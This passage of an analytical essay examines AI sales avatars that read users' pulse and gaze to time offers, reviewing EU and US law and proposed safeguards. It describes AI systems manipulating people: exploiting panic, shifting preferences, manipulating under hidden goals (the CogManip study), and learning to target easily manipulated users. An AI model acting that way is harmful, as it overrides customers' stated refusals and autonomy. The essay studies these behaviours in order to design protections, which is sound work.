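No company is publicly known to use the kind of system described in the last row, in which software reads a customer's involuntary signals during a conversation, changes its sales pitch and measures the signals again. This is weak evidence that nobody does it, because a company would have little reason to announce such a system and customers, like the participants in Wei and colleagues' study, would struggle to spot it.

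Some consumer products have parts of the loop. Hume AI says its voice interface learns from users' reactions. *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) singles out Apple's Vision Pro and Meta's Quest 3 as consumer headsets that blend virtual objects convincingly into a real room. The Vision Pro tracks the wearer's eyes but normally shares only the wearer's selections with apps. Neither headset has a heart-rate sensor, so a seller would need to get the pulse from another source, such as a watch.

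### A loop in a patent

The fullest description of a commercial loop is in a patent Amazon obtained in 2022 for a system that estimates a person's emotional state, sets a target state, shows content meant to produce it, measures the effect, and continues until the person reaches the target. *Biomanipulation* (Donohue, 2025) quotes Amazon's example of a video game that adds zombies to a scene until the player is scared enough. The sensors could include cameras, microphones and heart-rate monitors. The system would also record which content causes which emotion and how long each person takes to move from one emotion to another.

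The reference in this loop is an emotion, while in Rosenberg's it is a sponsor's agenda. A player who buys a horror game wants to be scared, so the two kinds of loop can be very different ethically. But a shop that ran Amazon's loop just before taking a biometric reading would cause the signal it then treated as interest. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, but it doesn't show that the owner built the invention or that it works.

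Laura Donohue, a law professor at Georgetown, uses "biomanipulation" to mean using biometric data to analyse, predict and manipulate people's beliefs, desires, emotions, thinking or behaviour. She argues that legal scholars have missed it. Those who write about biometrics mostly discuss fingerprints, faces and DNA, while those who write about online manipulation mostly leave out biometrics. She counts 12,000 to 19,000 biometric-related patents and applications a year from six large companies between 2012 and 2022. That figure alone is weak evidence about manipulation, because it also includes ways of identifying people, which is what NEC, one of the six companies, mainly advertises.

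Donohue's definition is very broad. She describes a patent for a baby monitor that infers a child's stage of sleep from movement and breathing, then adjusts the room's temperature or plays music. She accepts that parents may welcome this, but considers it different in kind from earlier technology. A law against everything that fits her definition could forbid the monitor as well as the avatar, so legislators would need a further test, such as whether the loop benefits the person it measures.

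Donohue also worries that people remain open to manipulation for life because they can't change their biometric markers. This argument is strong for irises, which stay much the same for decades, but weaker for a racing pulse, since someone flustered by a countdown clock this year may find it tiresome next year.

### Europe's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the obvious place to look for a rule against the avatar. Since February 2025, Article 5 has forbidden manipulative AI systems, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The ban applies only if all four of these conditions hold:

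1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Its aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The result causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

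Suppose the avatar secretly times its question to the moment when the user's eyes settle on the offer. A regulator could argue that this meets the first condition, because nobody in the gaze experiments noticed the timing. The second condition is harder to argue, since the user still sees the price and the terms.

The third is awkward because the effect is statistical. If the laboratory figures held, the timing would persuade 200 to 400 of 10,000 customers who were otherwise equally likely to subscribe or decline. They would make up about 4% to 7% of all subscribers in that group, but neither the customers nor the company could tell whose decisions the timing had changed.

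The avatar probably does not meet the fourth condition for a ban. A subscription at ten dollars a month costs 120 dollars a year, which is not significant harm for most people. But the Act also counts harm to groups, and 400 unwanted subscriptions would cost customers 48,000 dollars a year. With a million torn customers instead of 10,000, the figure would be 4.8 million. The courts would have to decide whether many small losses can add up to significant harm. A gambling or loan app that used the same timing would be much easier to prosecute.

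Because the second condition covers "aim or effect", a company whose system learned manipulation by itself couldn't escape the ban merely by showing that nobody had told the avatar to play a thriller before each reading. It could still argue that a technique no one had planned was not "purposefully" manipulative.

Article 5 also forbids exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. A healthy, well-paid adult who is flustered for 30 seconds has none of these vulnerabilities, even though a sensor can detect that state. This ban also applies only where the harm is significant.

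### The seller and the customer on the same call

A separate ban in Article 5 covers AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It applies even without proof of harm. The usual justification is that workers and pupils can't refuse as easily as a shopper, who can leave the shop.

An employer in the EU may not use software to judge from a seller's voice whether she is anxious during a sales call, but the ban does not stop it from using the same software on her customer. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices make this distinction for call centres. The result is odd because the customer, though he may be free to hang up, is the person the call is meant to influence. Under the same ban, McDonald's could scan its customers' faces for moods, but not the faces of the staff serving them.

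The Act applies to companies that place AI systems on the EU market wherever they are based, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Moving abroad therefore doesn't exempt products sold in Europe from the ban. The Decoder reports that MorphCast responded to the ban by moving its headquarters from Florence to the San Francisco Bay Area.

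Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required businesses that use emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it, including customers, that the system is operating. The European Commission (2026) issued guidelines on these duties in July, with a section on emotion recognition, and warns on its website that people increasingly encounter the technology without knowing. But Article 50 doesn't restrict what companies may use AI for, as the law firm Paul, Weiss points out in *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*.

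The virtual shop could therefore display a notice and continue. EU data-protection law would also require it to state why it collects the readings and, if a pulse counts as health data, usually to get explicit consent. That consent would let the shop process the pulse data but wouldn't commit the user to buying anything. How much a notice would protect people is uncertain, since disclosure didn't clearly protect them in Wei and colleagues' experiment.

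The company might even avoid the notice. The Act defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, and a persuasion loop can work without identifying emotions, so the company could say that its software only predicts purchases. A regulator could answer that predicting a purchase means inferring an intention. That seems the better reading, but the notice requirement would depend on it.

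### What the Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to simplify it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) did not change the manipulation ban or the workplace ban. It added two bans to Article 5, one on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent and one on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), the new bans apply from 2 December 2026.

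The Act classes permitted emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The most important change for the virtual shop is that the EU postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Until then, a shop that reads its customers' emotions has to tell them, but doesn't have to meet the high-risk requirements.

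The Omnibus clarifies that if a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until the design changes significantly. An avatar that keeps training on customers' reactions might lose this exemption, although the company would presumably argue that the training is routine maintenance.

### American laws about bodies and bills

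The United States has no federal law on emotion recognition in shops, and Donohue notes that state biometric laws cover only a few biometrics. The best-known, in Illinois, requires companies to get written permission before collecting fingerprints, voiceprints, scans of the retina or iris, or scans of face or hand geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. The law may cover face-reading software, but it does not cover pulse data.

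Laws on neural data may not protect the virtual shop's users either. Colorado protects data from a person's nervous system only if a company uses or intends to use it for identification. The virtual shop already has the user's identity and uses the data to measure their reactions, so Colorado's law probably doesn't apply. California's consumer privacy law has no such condition and lets people limit what companies do with their neural data, but it excludes anything inferred from "nonneural information". A pulse sensor measures blood flow, so its data probably falls outside the law. Skin conductance is more debatable, because nerves drive the sweat glands but the electrodes measure the sweat.

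Washington State's My Health My Data Act comes closer to covering the shop, because it lists vital signs among the health data it can protect. A company generally needs consent to collect health data for anything beyond providing the product a customer asked for. That consent has to be a clear affirmative act, so an involuntary reaction such as a faster pulse wouldn't count.

Consumer law is more useful when the company takes money. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act requires online sellers to get express informed consent before charging someone for a subscription that renews unless they cancel. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce it without relying on any theory of emotion. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the FTC's claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made cancelling difficult.

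The FTC can also act against deceptive and unfair practices. A false statement that the user's pulse jumped at the premium plan would be deceptive if it was likely to affect their decision. Unfairness is harder to prove, because the practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Many small losses can count as substantial injury, but the company would say that anyone who disliked the second request could decline again.

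### California's rule for workers

California's AB 1883, which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on 30 September 2026, resembles Europe's workplace ban. The official text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise or predict employees' emotional state or to collect their neural data. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (National Law Review, *Four New California Laws Reshape the Rules for Workplace AI*, 2026), so it does not yet apply in December 2026.

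Earlier versions of the bill also restricted inferences from the way people walk and some uses of facial recognition. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that employers can track even sweat and body temperature. In the version it analysed, employers could use surveillance tools for safety only if the tools made no AI inferences about emotion. The final safety clause is less clear on this point, so an employer might try to defend a stress monitor for forklift drivers as a safety device.

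Lawyers already disagree about who can enforce the law. The article on the four laws claims that employees can sue. National Law Review's *California Governor Signs 3 Bills Targeting AI and Workplace Surveillance* (2026) concludes that they can't sue under the law itself but may be able to seek penalties on the state's behalf through another statute. CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) supports the second view, since it shows that legislators removed a clause allowing employees to sue. Some of the confusion may come from a sentence that remains in the law, under which an employee may "recover a penalty".

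That penalty is at most 500 dollars for each violation. If every monitored employee counted as one violation, a firm with 1,000 of them would risk 500,000 dollars, but a firm with ten would risk only 5,000. None of this helps the user in the virtual shop, who isn't an employee, though it would help a human seller in California whose employer wanted to score her enthusiasm while she talked to customers.

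### What the avatar could still do

The virtual shop's worst conduct is already illegal, with or without sensors. EU consumer law requires an online customer to acknowledge explicitly that an order obliges them to pay, and a customer who hasn't done so isn't bound by the contract. The table covers the case where the shop sells to ordinary adults for ten dollars a month and nobody suffers significant harm.

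| What the shop does | In the EU | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Treats a raised pulse as agreement and charges the user | Illegal, and the contract doesn't bind the user | Illegal without express informed consent |
| Falsely tells the user that their pulse jumped | Illegal if it is likely to affect their decision | Illegal if it is likely to affect their decision |
| Secretly reads the user's emotions and asks again when they are flustered | Breaks the duty to inform | Depends on the state and the sensor |
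| Does the same after telling the user and getting consent to collect the data | Probably legal | Probably legal |
| Reads its own sales staff for signs of boredom | Illegal | Illegal in California from January 2027 |

The fourth row is the closed persuasion loop itself, with a notice attached. The AI Act has no rule against the loop as such, and the harm threshold in its manipulation ban leaves most ordinary selling outside the ban. Rosenberg complained about this gap in an article for CEPA, a policy institute, writing that the Act deals with conversational manipulation only "peripherally", for example by limiting real-time biometric sensing, and never mentions conversational AI. He seems to have written before the EU finished the Act, and the manipulation ban does cover conversations, as it covers any other technique. His example is also a poor one if he meant the Act's limits on real-time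 biometric identification, which concern police searching for people in public places.

Some lawmakers would call the harm threshold a sensible limit. A ban without one could cover soft music in restaurants, and there is still little evidence that bodily feedback persuades anyone. Rosenberg himself writes in his chapter on augmented reality that using AI agents to upsell customers "is not a societal threat", and that propaganda worries him more. But the threshold applies to the harm done by a single decision, while a loop's operator can make money from millions of decisions that each do very little harm.

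In the CEPA article, Rosenberg proposes barring AI systems from using people's verbal and emotional reactions in real time to persuade them. This would stop the avatar from acting on a racing pulse. Taken literally, it would also stop a shop's chatbot from answering a customer who typed that the plan was too expensive, and an exercise app from changing its encouragement when the user complained. A narrower ban could cover only the use of involuntary signals to sell something. The chatbot could then answer objections, but the law would have to specify whether tone of voice counts as involuntary.

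## What safeguards would keep a person's stated answer in force?

The law leaves much of the avatar's behaviour unregulated, but headset makers and the shop's engineers could change the loop. Headset makers could stop the device from sending its readings to the shop. The engineers could keep the readings from the sales software, or train that software so that it gets no reward for upsetting a user. They could also stop it from asking again after a "no". There seem to be no experiments on whether any of these measures protects customers who have refused an offer, so most of the evidence comes from simulations and companies' accounts of their own products.

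### What headsets keep from apps

One safeguard is to keep biometric readings from the seller, who then can't respond to them. Apple's Vision Pro comes close to this for gaze. The wearer presses a button by looking at it and tapping two fingers together, and according to Apple's *Eyes, Hands & Privacy* (2025), the headset does not share eye input with apps, websites or Apple. Apple explains elsewhere that where people look can reveal what they are thinking, such as which links they almost clicked. In the virtual shop, the seller would learn that the user had pressed "decline", but not that they had looked at the offer for two seconds first.

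Eye tracking on Meta's Quest Pro headset is off until the wearer switches it on. According to Meta's *Eye Tracking Privacy Notice* (2025), the headset then takes images of the eyes, works out where they are looking and deletes the images. Apps with the wearer's permission receive the direction of gaze in real time. Deleting the images makes it harder to identify someone by their irises, but a seller can time a question using gaze direction alone. Meta restricts what developers may do with the data, but says it does not control how other companies' apps use, store or share it.

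Android apps also have to ask for permission. Google's *Understand permissions for XR* (extended reality, which includes virtual and augmented reality) lists separate permissions for approximate gaze, precise gaze and facial expressions. But each permission covers a type of data, not how the app uses it. A user who shares their gaze with a shopping app to select things by looking at them also gives the app the data it needs to time a question. Even approximate gaze may be enough for this if the offer fills a third of the view.

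Some features can use gaze without giving it to the app. Apple's *What's new in visionOS 27* describes a way for a remote computer to send high-quality images only for roughly where the wearer is looking. According to a reply in the Apple developer forum thread *Opening gaze data to streamer developers?*, the eye data goes to a separate extension that needs special authorisation. If the separation works, a game can look sharper without its maker learning where players look.

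A seller without access to gaze data can still use other sources. Head direction is a rough substitute, and Meta uses it to aim an avatar's eyes when eye tracking is off. A watch could supply the person's pulse. The limits on gaze data are also company policies, which a later update could relax.

### Keeping readings out of the sales pitch

A rule could instead let devices collect the readings but forbid using them to persuade people. In his 2023 paper, Rosenberg asks regulators to consider banning platforms from "closing the loop" around people for persuasive purposes. His example is a ban on tracking people's emotional reactions through their voice, face or other biometrics. A ban on tracking is easier to enforce than a ban on use, because an inspector can check whether a program receives a pulse reading without having to work out what it does with it. But a tracking ban would also stop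 software from using the reading to slow down a scene when the wearer feels sick.

If the shop kept the reading for that purpose, it would need a barrier between the comfort software and the sales software. Information could still get through indirectly. For example, if the scene slows whenever the user's pulse jumps, the avatar can detect the slowdown and offer a discount at that moment, even though it doesn't receive the pulse. A ban on using the reading would also have to cover such by-products.

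In his article on conversational agents, Rosenberg also suggests banning the storage of data about which styles and tactics work on a particular person. This would stop a platform from sharing with one shop the tactics that wore a customer down in another. It would not stop the avatar from adapting within a single conversation, or from applying a rule learned from other people. A company could find out from paid volunteers that discounts work best on people with a fast pulse, then use that rule on strangers without storing anything about them.

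Rosenberg supports his case with an experiment in which people who debated GPT-4 had 81.7% higher odds of increased agreement with their opponent than people who debated humans. The chatbot had no biometric sensors, so the result supports limits on AI persuasion in general more than limits on the use of pulse and gaze. The case for his narrower ban is mostly precautionary. The ban would do honest sellers little harm if biometric feedback turned out to be useless, and it would be easier to pass before companies had built a business on that feedback.

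### A reward that ignores the user's mood

Engineers can stop rewarding the avatar for a fast pulse, but an avatar rewarded only for sales may still learn to cause panic if panicked customers buy more. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to remove that incentive. It calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state that part should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. The paper's example is a person's political beliefs, and a customer's mood would also fit.

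Their method gives an action no credit for results it gets by changing the delicate part. Let *U*(*a*, *m*) be the chance of a sale if the avatar sends message *a* to a user in mood *m*. Let *m*ₐ be the mood the message causes, and *m*₀ the mood the user would be in if the avatar said nothing.

ordinary score = *U*(*a*, *m*ₐ)

path-specific score = *U*(*a*, *m*₀)

The table uses invented figures.

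| Message | Mood it causes | Chance of a sale to a calm user | Chance of a sale to a panicking user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to cancel | Calm | 8% | 7% |
| Sounds an alarm and says the offer ends in ten seconds | Panic | 4% | 12% |

With the ordinary score, the alarm beats the explanation by 12% to 8%. With the path-specific score, a calm user counts as calm throughout, so the explanation wins by 8% to 4%. But if the user is already panicking because their child has just screamed in the next room, the alarm wins again, by 12% to 7%, because the method removes the avatar's incentive to cause panic but not its incentive to exploit existing panic.

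Farquhar and colleagues show the same behaviour in a small simulation. An agent earns 1 point for reaching an ice cream by a long path and 10 for taking a short path blocked by a person. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. The path-specific agent takes the long path unless the person is in the river for some other reason. Taking the short path may be acceptable when it is empty, but a customer would want protection from both kinds of seller.

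The method also needs an estimate of what the user's mood would have been without the shop's influence. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that psychological states are hard to observe, and that experiments alone can't generally measure these effects over several steps. To avoid rewarding changes in mood, the shop would have to model mood, perhaps with the sensors it would lose under a privacy rule.

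*Agent Incentives* (2021) describes a simpler design, which rewards a content recommender for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. If the predictions are based on the user's original opinions, the system gains no reward by changing those opinions. A shop could similarly reward its avatar for offering what the customer already wanted. This would remove the avatar's incentive to create new desires, but would also give it no reward for correcting a customer's mistaken belief about the price.

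Removing a system's incentive to influence people doesn't stop it from influencing them by accident. Farquhar and colleagues also simulated content recommendation, with users who grew more interested in whatever they saw. Their method slowed the drift in users' tastes without much loss of accuracy but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations changed tastes a little.

A designer can also penalise a system for shifting users' preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) rewarded a simulated recommender for also serving the tastes users started with and the tastes they would have developed if it had shown them random content. Its score by users' starting tastes rose from −0.08 to 6.21, while engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. The researchers call the drop in engagement slight, but few companies would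 describe a 30% drop that way. The researchers had also set up the simulation so that the recommender would benefit from shifting tastes, and they warn that the results may not carry over to real users.

None of these methods settles which of a person's preferences to serve when those preferences change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user called Bob who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. The system loses 100 points for showing him the first one and gains 100 for each one after he converts, so a system that maximizes its total over three or more steps will convert him. Serving only his original preferences avoids this, but if he had started as a believer, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories even though he might have changed his mind. The researchers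 compared eight possible objectives and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical.

### How long a refusal lasts

A rule applied at the point of decision can protect each refusal, whereas an objective works on average over many conversations. One such rule is a lock-out, under which the avatar may not raise the offer again for a fixed time after a "no", whatever the sensors detect. The experiment with the imitation Netflix supports limiting repeat requests, since nagging alone got people to share more data, but it doesn't show how long the lock-out should last.

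The length of the lock-out matters a great deal. Suppose again that a user has a 5% chance of giving in to each request. With ten requests in one visit, the chance of giving in at least once is 40%. With one request a month, the chance over a year is still 46%. It falls to 19% with one request a quarter and 5% with one a year. A month-long lock-out would therefore mostly spread the pressure out. A rule that protected the refusal would let only the user reopen the subject.

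The lock-out also has to cover more than the exact offer. If it applied only to the monthly subscription, the avatar could immediately propose a free week that turns into one. But with a lock-out on everything the shop sells, a user who had declined at ten dollars might never hear that the price had fallen to five. The shop could post the new price on a page the user can open, without letting the avatar bring it up. If the rule allows the avatar to ask again later, the date should be fixed in advance so that the avatar can't wait until the user looks tired.

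This rule restricts the seller, while the user can return and subscribe at any time. Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe a harder case, in which Alice restricts herself. She asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant obeys, her earlier instruction has no effect, but if it always refuses, she can't change her mind. She could choose a delay when she first gives the instruction, so that the assistant places the order only if she still wants it an hour later. The delay doesn't show which of her decisions is right, but the assistant would act on what she told it and not on her pulse.

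For payments, the simplest safeguard is to write the charging software so that only a deliberate "yes" can start a charge. Bodily signals would go to a separate function that can only pause the sale. The shop would then follow the both-required rule. An inspector could test the software by replaying one recorded refusal with thousands of different pulse readings and checking that none produces a charge.

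The pause should lead to one neutral question, such as "Would you like to stop here?" If the avatar instead says that the user seems unsure and offers a discount, the pause becomes another sales pitch. The pause should also never apply to refusals or cancellations, because a tearful avatar could then block them.

### Lights, switches and logs

Outsiders need a way to check that a shop follows such rules. A notice that the shop uses sensors is the easiest safeguard to require, but it may not help much. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, opinions moved about as much after disclosure as before. After the disclosure, participants believed the chatbot was receiving their data in both remaining conversations, although it received data in only one.

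Wei and colleagues also cite research in which labels on AI-generated social-media posts changed people's beliefs about whether AI was involved, but had little effect on how they engaged with the posts. Warnings can help in some settings, since people who expect a persuasion attempt may prepare counter-arguments. But if a shop warns users that it may adapt to their pulse, they have little to argue against, because they can't tell which sentence their pulse affected.

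Wei and colleagues therefore make three proposals. One is a persistent indicator that shows when an agent can access bodily data and when it uses that data to shape a reply. They want it to describe the flow of data, not the system's guess about the user's feelings. This is sensible because a message such as "you seem excited" could be wrong and, like the false heartbeat, might influence the reader. "Pulse used for this reply" is safer, though people may stop noticing it after the first day.

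They also want a mode that works without sensing, which users can select during a conversation without losing access to the service. It would remove both the readings and the instruction to adapt to them. Removing only the readings might leave much of the effect, since the instruction alone may have made their chatbot more persuasive. The shop could still undermine the mode by hiding the switch or reserving discounts for people who leave the sensors on. Keeping the sensors off by default would protect users who never open the settings.

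Their last proposal is a log of which signals were available, when the model received them and which instructions to adapt were active. *CogManip* (2026), a study of chatbots' hidden goals, supports recording the instructions. It gave AI assistants goals such as steering the user towards an option, prolonging the conversation or making the user more dependent. These goals clearly changed DeepSeek-V3.2's tactics but had almost no effect on how manipulative GPT-5.4 was. The paper recommends auditing instructions and objectives. It also found signs of manipulation without any explicit prompt, so a log with no manipulative instructions would not prove that the model hadn't manipulated the user.

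A log creates a privacy problem if it stores the readings themselves. Wei and colleagues' list doesn't require storing them, since the shop could record that the model received a pulse reading at 3.15 without recording the number. But their list leaves out what the headset was showing, so an investigator could see that the pulse reading came just before the offer, but not that the headset showed a thriller just before the reading. The user should also get a copy of the log, because otherwise the company would hold the only evidence against itself.

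None of the three proposals has supporting evidence yet. Wei and colleagues did not test an indicator, did not let participants switch off the sensing, and did not ask anyone to investigate a log.

### People who speak with their eyes

Strict limits on sensors have drawbacks, including for some of the people they are meant to protect. In *How do you get continuous eye-gaze coordinates on visionOS?*, a developer of a communication app for disabled people reports that the Vision Pro highlights buttons in response to the wearer's gaze but doesn't give the app a usable gaze position. A pinch gesture works for most people but not for someone who can control only their eyes.

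For a person who communicates by eye gaze, a long look at the word "no" is a stated refusal. A rule that kept all gaze data from apps could block the very answer it was supposed to protect. The app needs a way to tell deliberate looks from stray ones, perhaps by asking the user to confirm by looking at a second button. A system-level keyboard could also let people type by eye and pass only the finished words to the app, although this wouldn't suit every user or every kind of communication.

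Tech Policy Press' *Where You Look Is Personal* notes that eye tracking offers accessibility benefits, but companies are also interested in using it for advertising and monitoring attention. Other biometric signals also have both helpful and commercial uses. Wei and colleagues cite stress support, coaching systems that respond to fatigue, and chatbots that help people use their phones less. A tutor that detected frustration could offer an easier problem. A ban on sensing would prevent these helpful uses as well as its use in sales.

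Some of the benefits are not well established, since a stress app can appear to work merely because high readings tend to fall on their own. But users have usually asked for the app's help, and a poorly timed breathing exercise does less harm than an unwanted contract. It therefore makes sense to accept weaker evidence from a support app than from a seller.

### One assistant with two jobs

Support and persuasion are harder to separate when the same assistant does both. Suppose an assistant in smart glasses reads the wearer's pulse to help with panic attacks, and its maker also sells a premium plan. Right after calming the wearer down, the assistant mentions the plan. The wearer is relieved and grateful, and wouldn't be if the assistant had not read their pulse.

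A rule could require a separate program to make any offer, without access to the readings or to the conversation about the panic attack, and not within, say, a day of that conversation. This would be better than requiring the assistant to stop receiving readings whenever it makes an offer, which would leave the earlier readings in its record of the conversation. The company would lose some sales, but that may be worth it to keep the wearer's trust.

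Persuasion can be part of the help, so a ban on all of it wouldn't work. A therapy program may encourage a frightened patient to continue an exercise they agreed to beforehand, and a running coach may talk a tired runner into one more lap. Safeguards can instead distinguish persuasion by who chose the goal and who gains from the answer. The runner set the goal and can change it, but if the coach recommends a brand of shoe because the brand pays for it, the coach is serving the brand's goal.

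This distinction is clear enough when someone pays, but some services never make a separate offer. If a free tutoring app earns money from the time pupils spend on it, each encouraging message may both help the pupil and keep them there longer. An inspector would have to look at what the company rewards. Even that may not be enough, because Williams and colleagues showed that a model trained only to please its users can learn to target the few who are easily manipulated. Sharma and colleagues suggest including people's control over their own decisions in the reward, which would at least reward the tutor for letting a pupil leave. Political persuasion also lacks a payment or contract that could trigger a rule, so it would need a ban that covered attempts to change opinions.

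### The virtual shop with safeguards

In the virtual shop, different safeguards would stop different tactics.

| What the shop tries | What would stop it | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Starts a subscription because the user's pulse rose | Charging software that accepts only a deliberate "yes" | A mislabelled button |
| Asks ten times in one visit | A lock-out after the first "no" | One more request when the lock-out ends |
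| Makes its first offer when the user's eyes settle on the price | A headset that withholds gaze | Timing based on head direction |
| Learns to frighten users before making an offer | A reward that gives no credit for changing their mood | Taking advantage of users who are already frightened |
| Uses last week's readings to choose today's pitch | A ban on storing what works on each person | Rules learned from other customers |
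| Changes its argument after the user types "too expensive" | Nothing, unless the law limits AI persuasion in general | Any argument the user will listen to |

The first two safeguards are the most dependable because they work whether or not the sensors do. Even a seller who could read emotions perfectly would need the user's "yes", and couldn't ask for it again during the lock-out. These safeguards are cheap to implement, and they don't take sensor features away from disabled users or people with stress apps. Keeping gaze and pulse data from sellers would also protect users before their first answer, when no lock-out has started.

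The last row is the difficult one, because the good evidence of persuasion is for chatbots that use only text. With every sensor cut off, the avatar could still ask what was wrong with the offer and answer each objection. Many customers would want that conversation, at least until they said "no". The lock-out would end it at that point, even if the avatar still had a good argument left.
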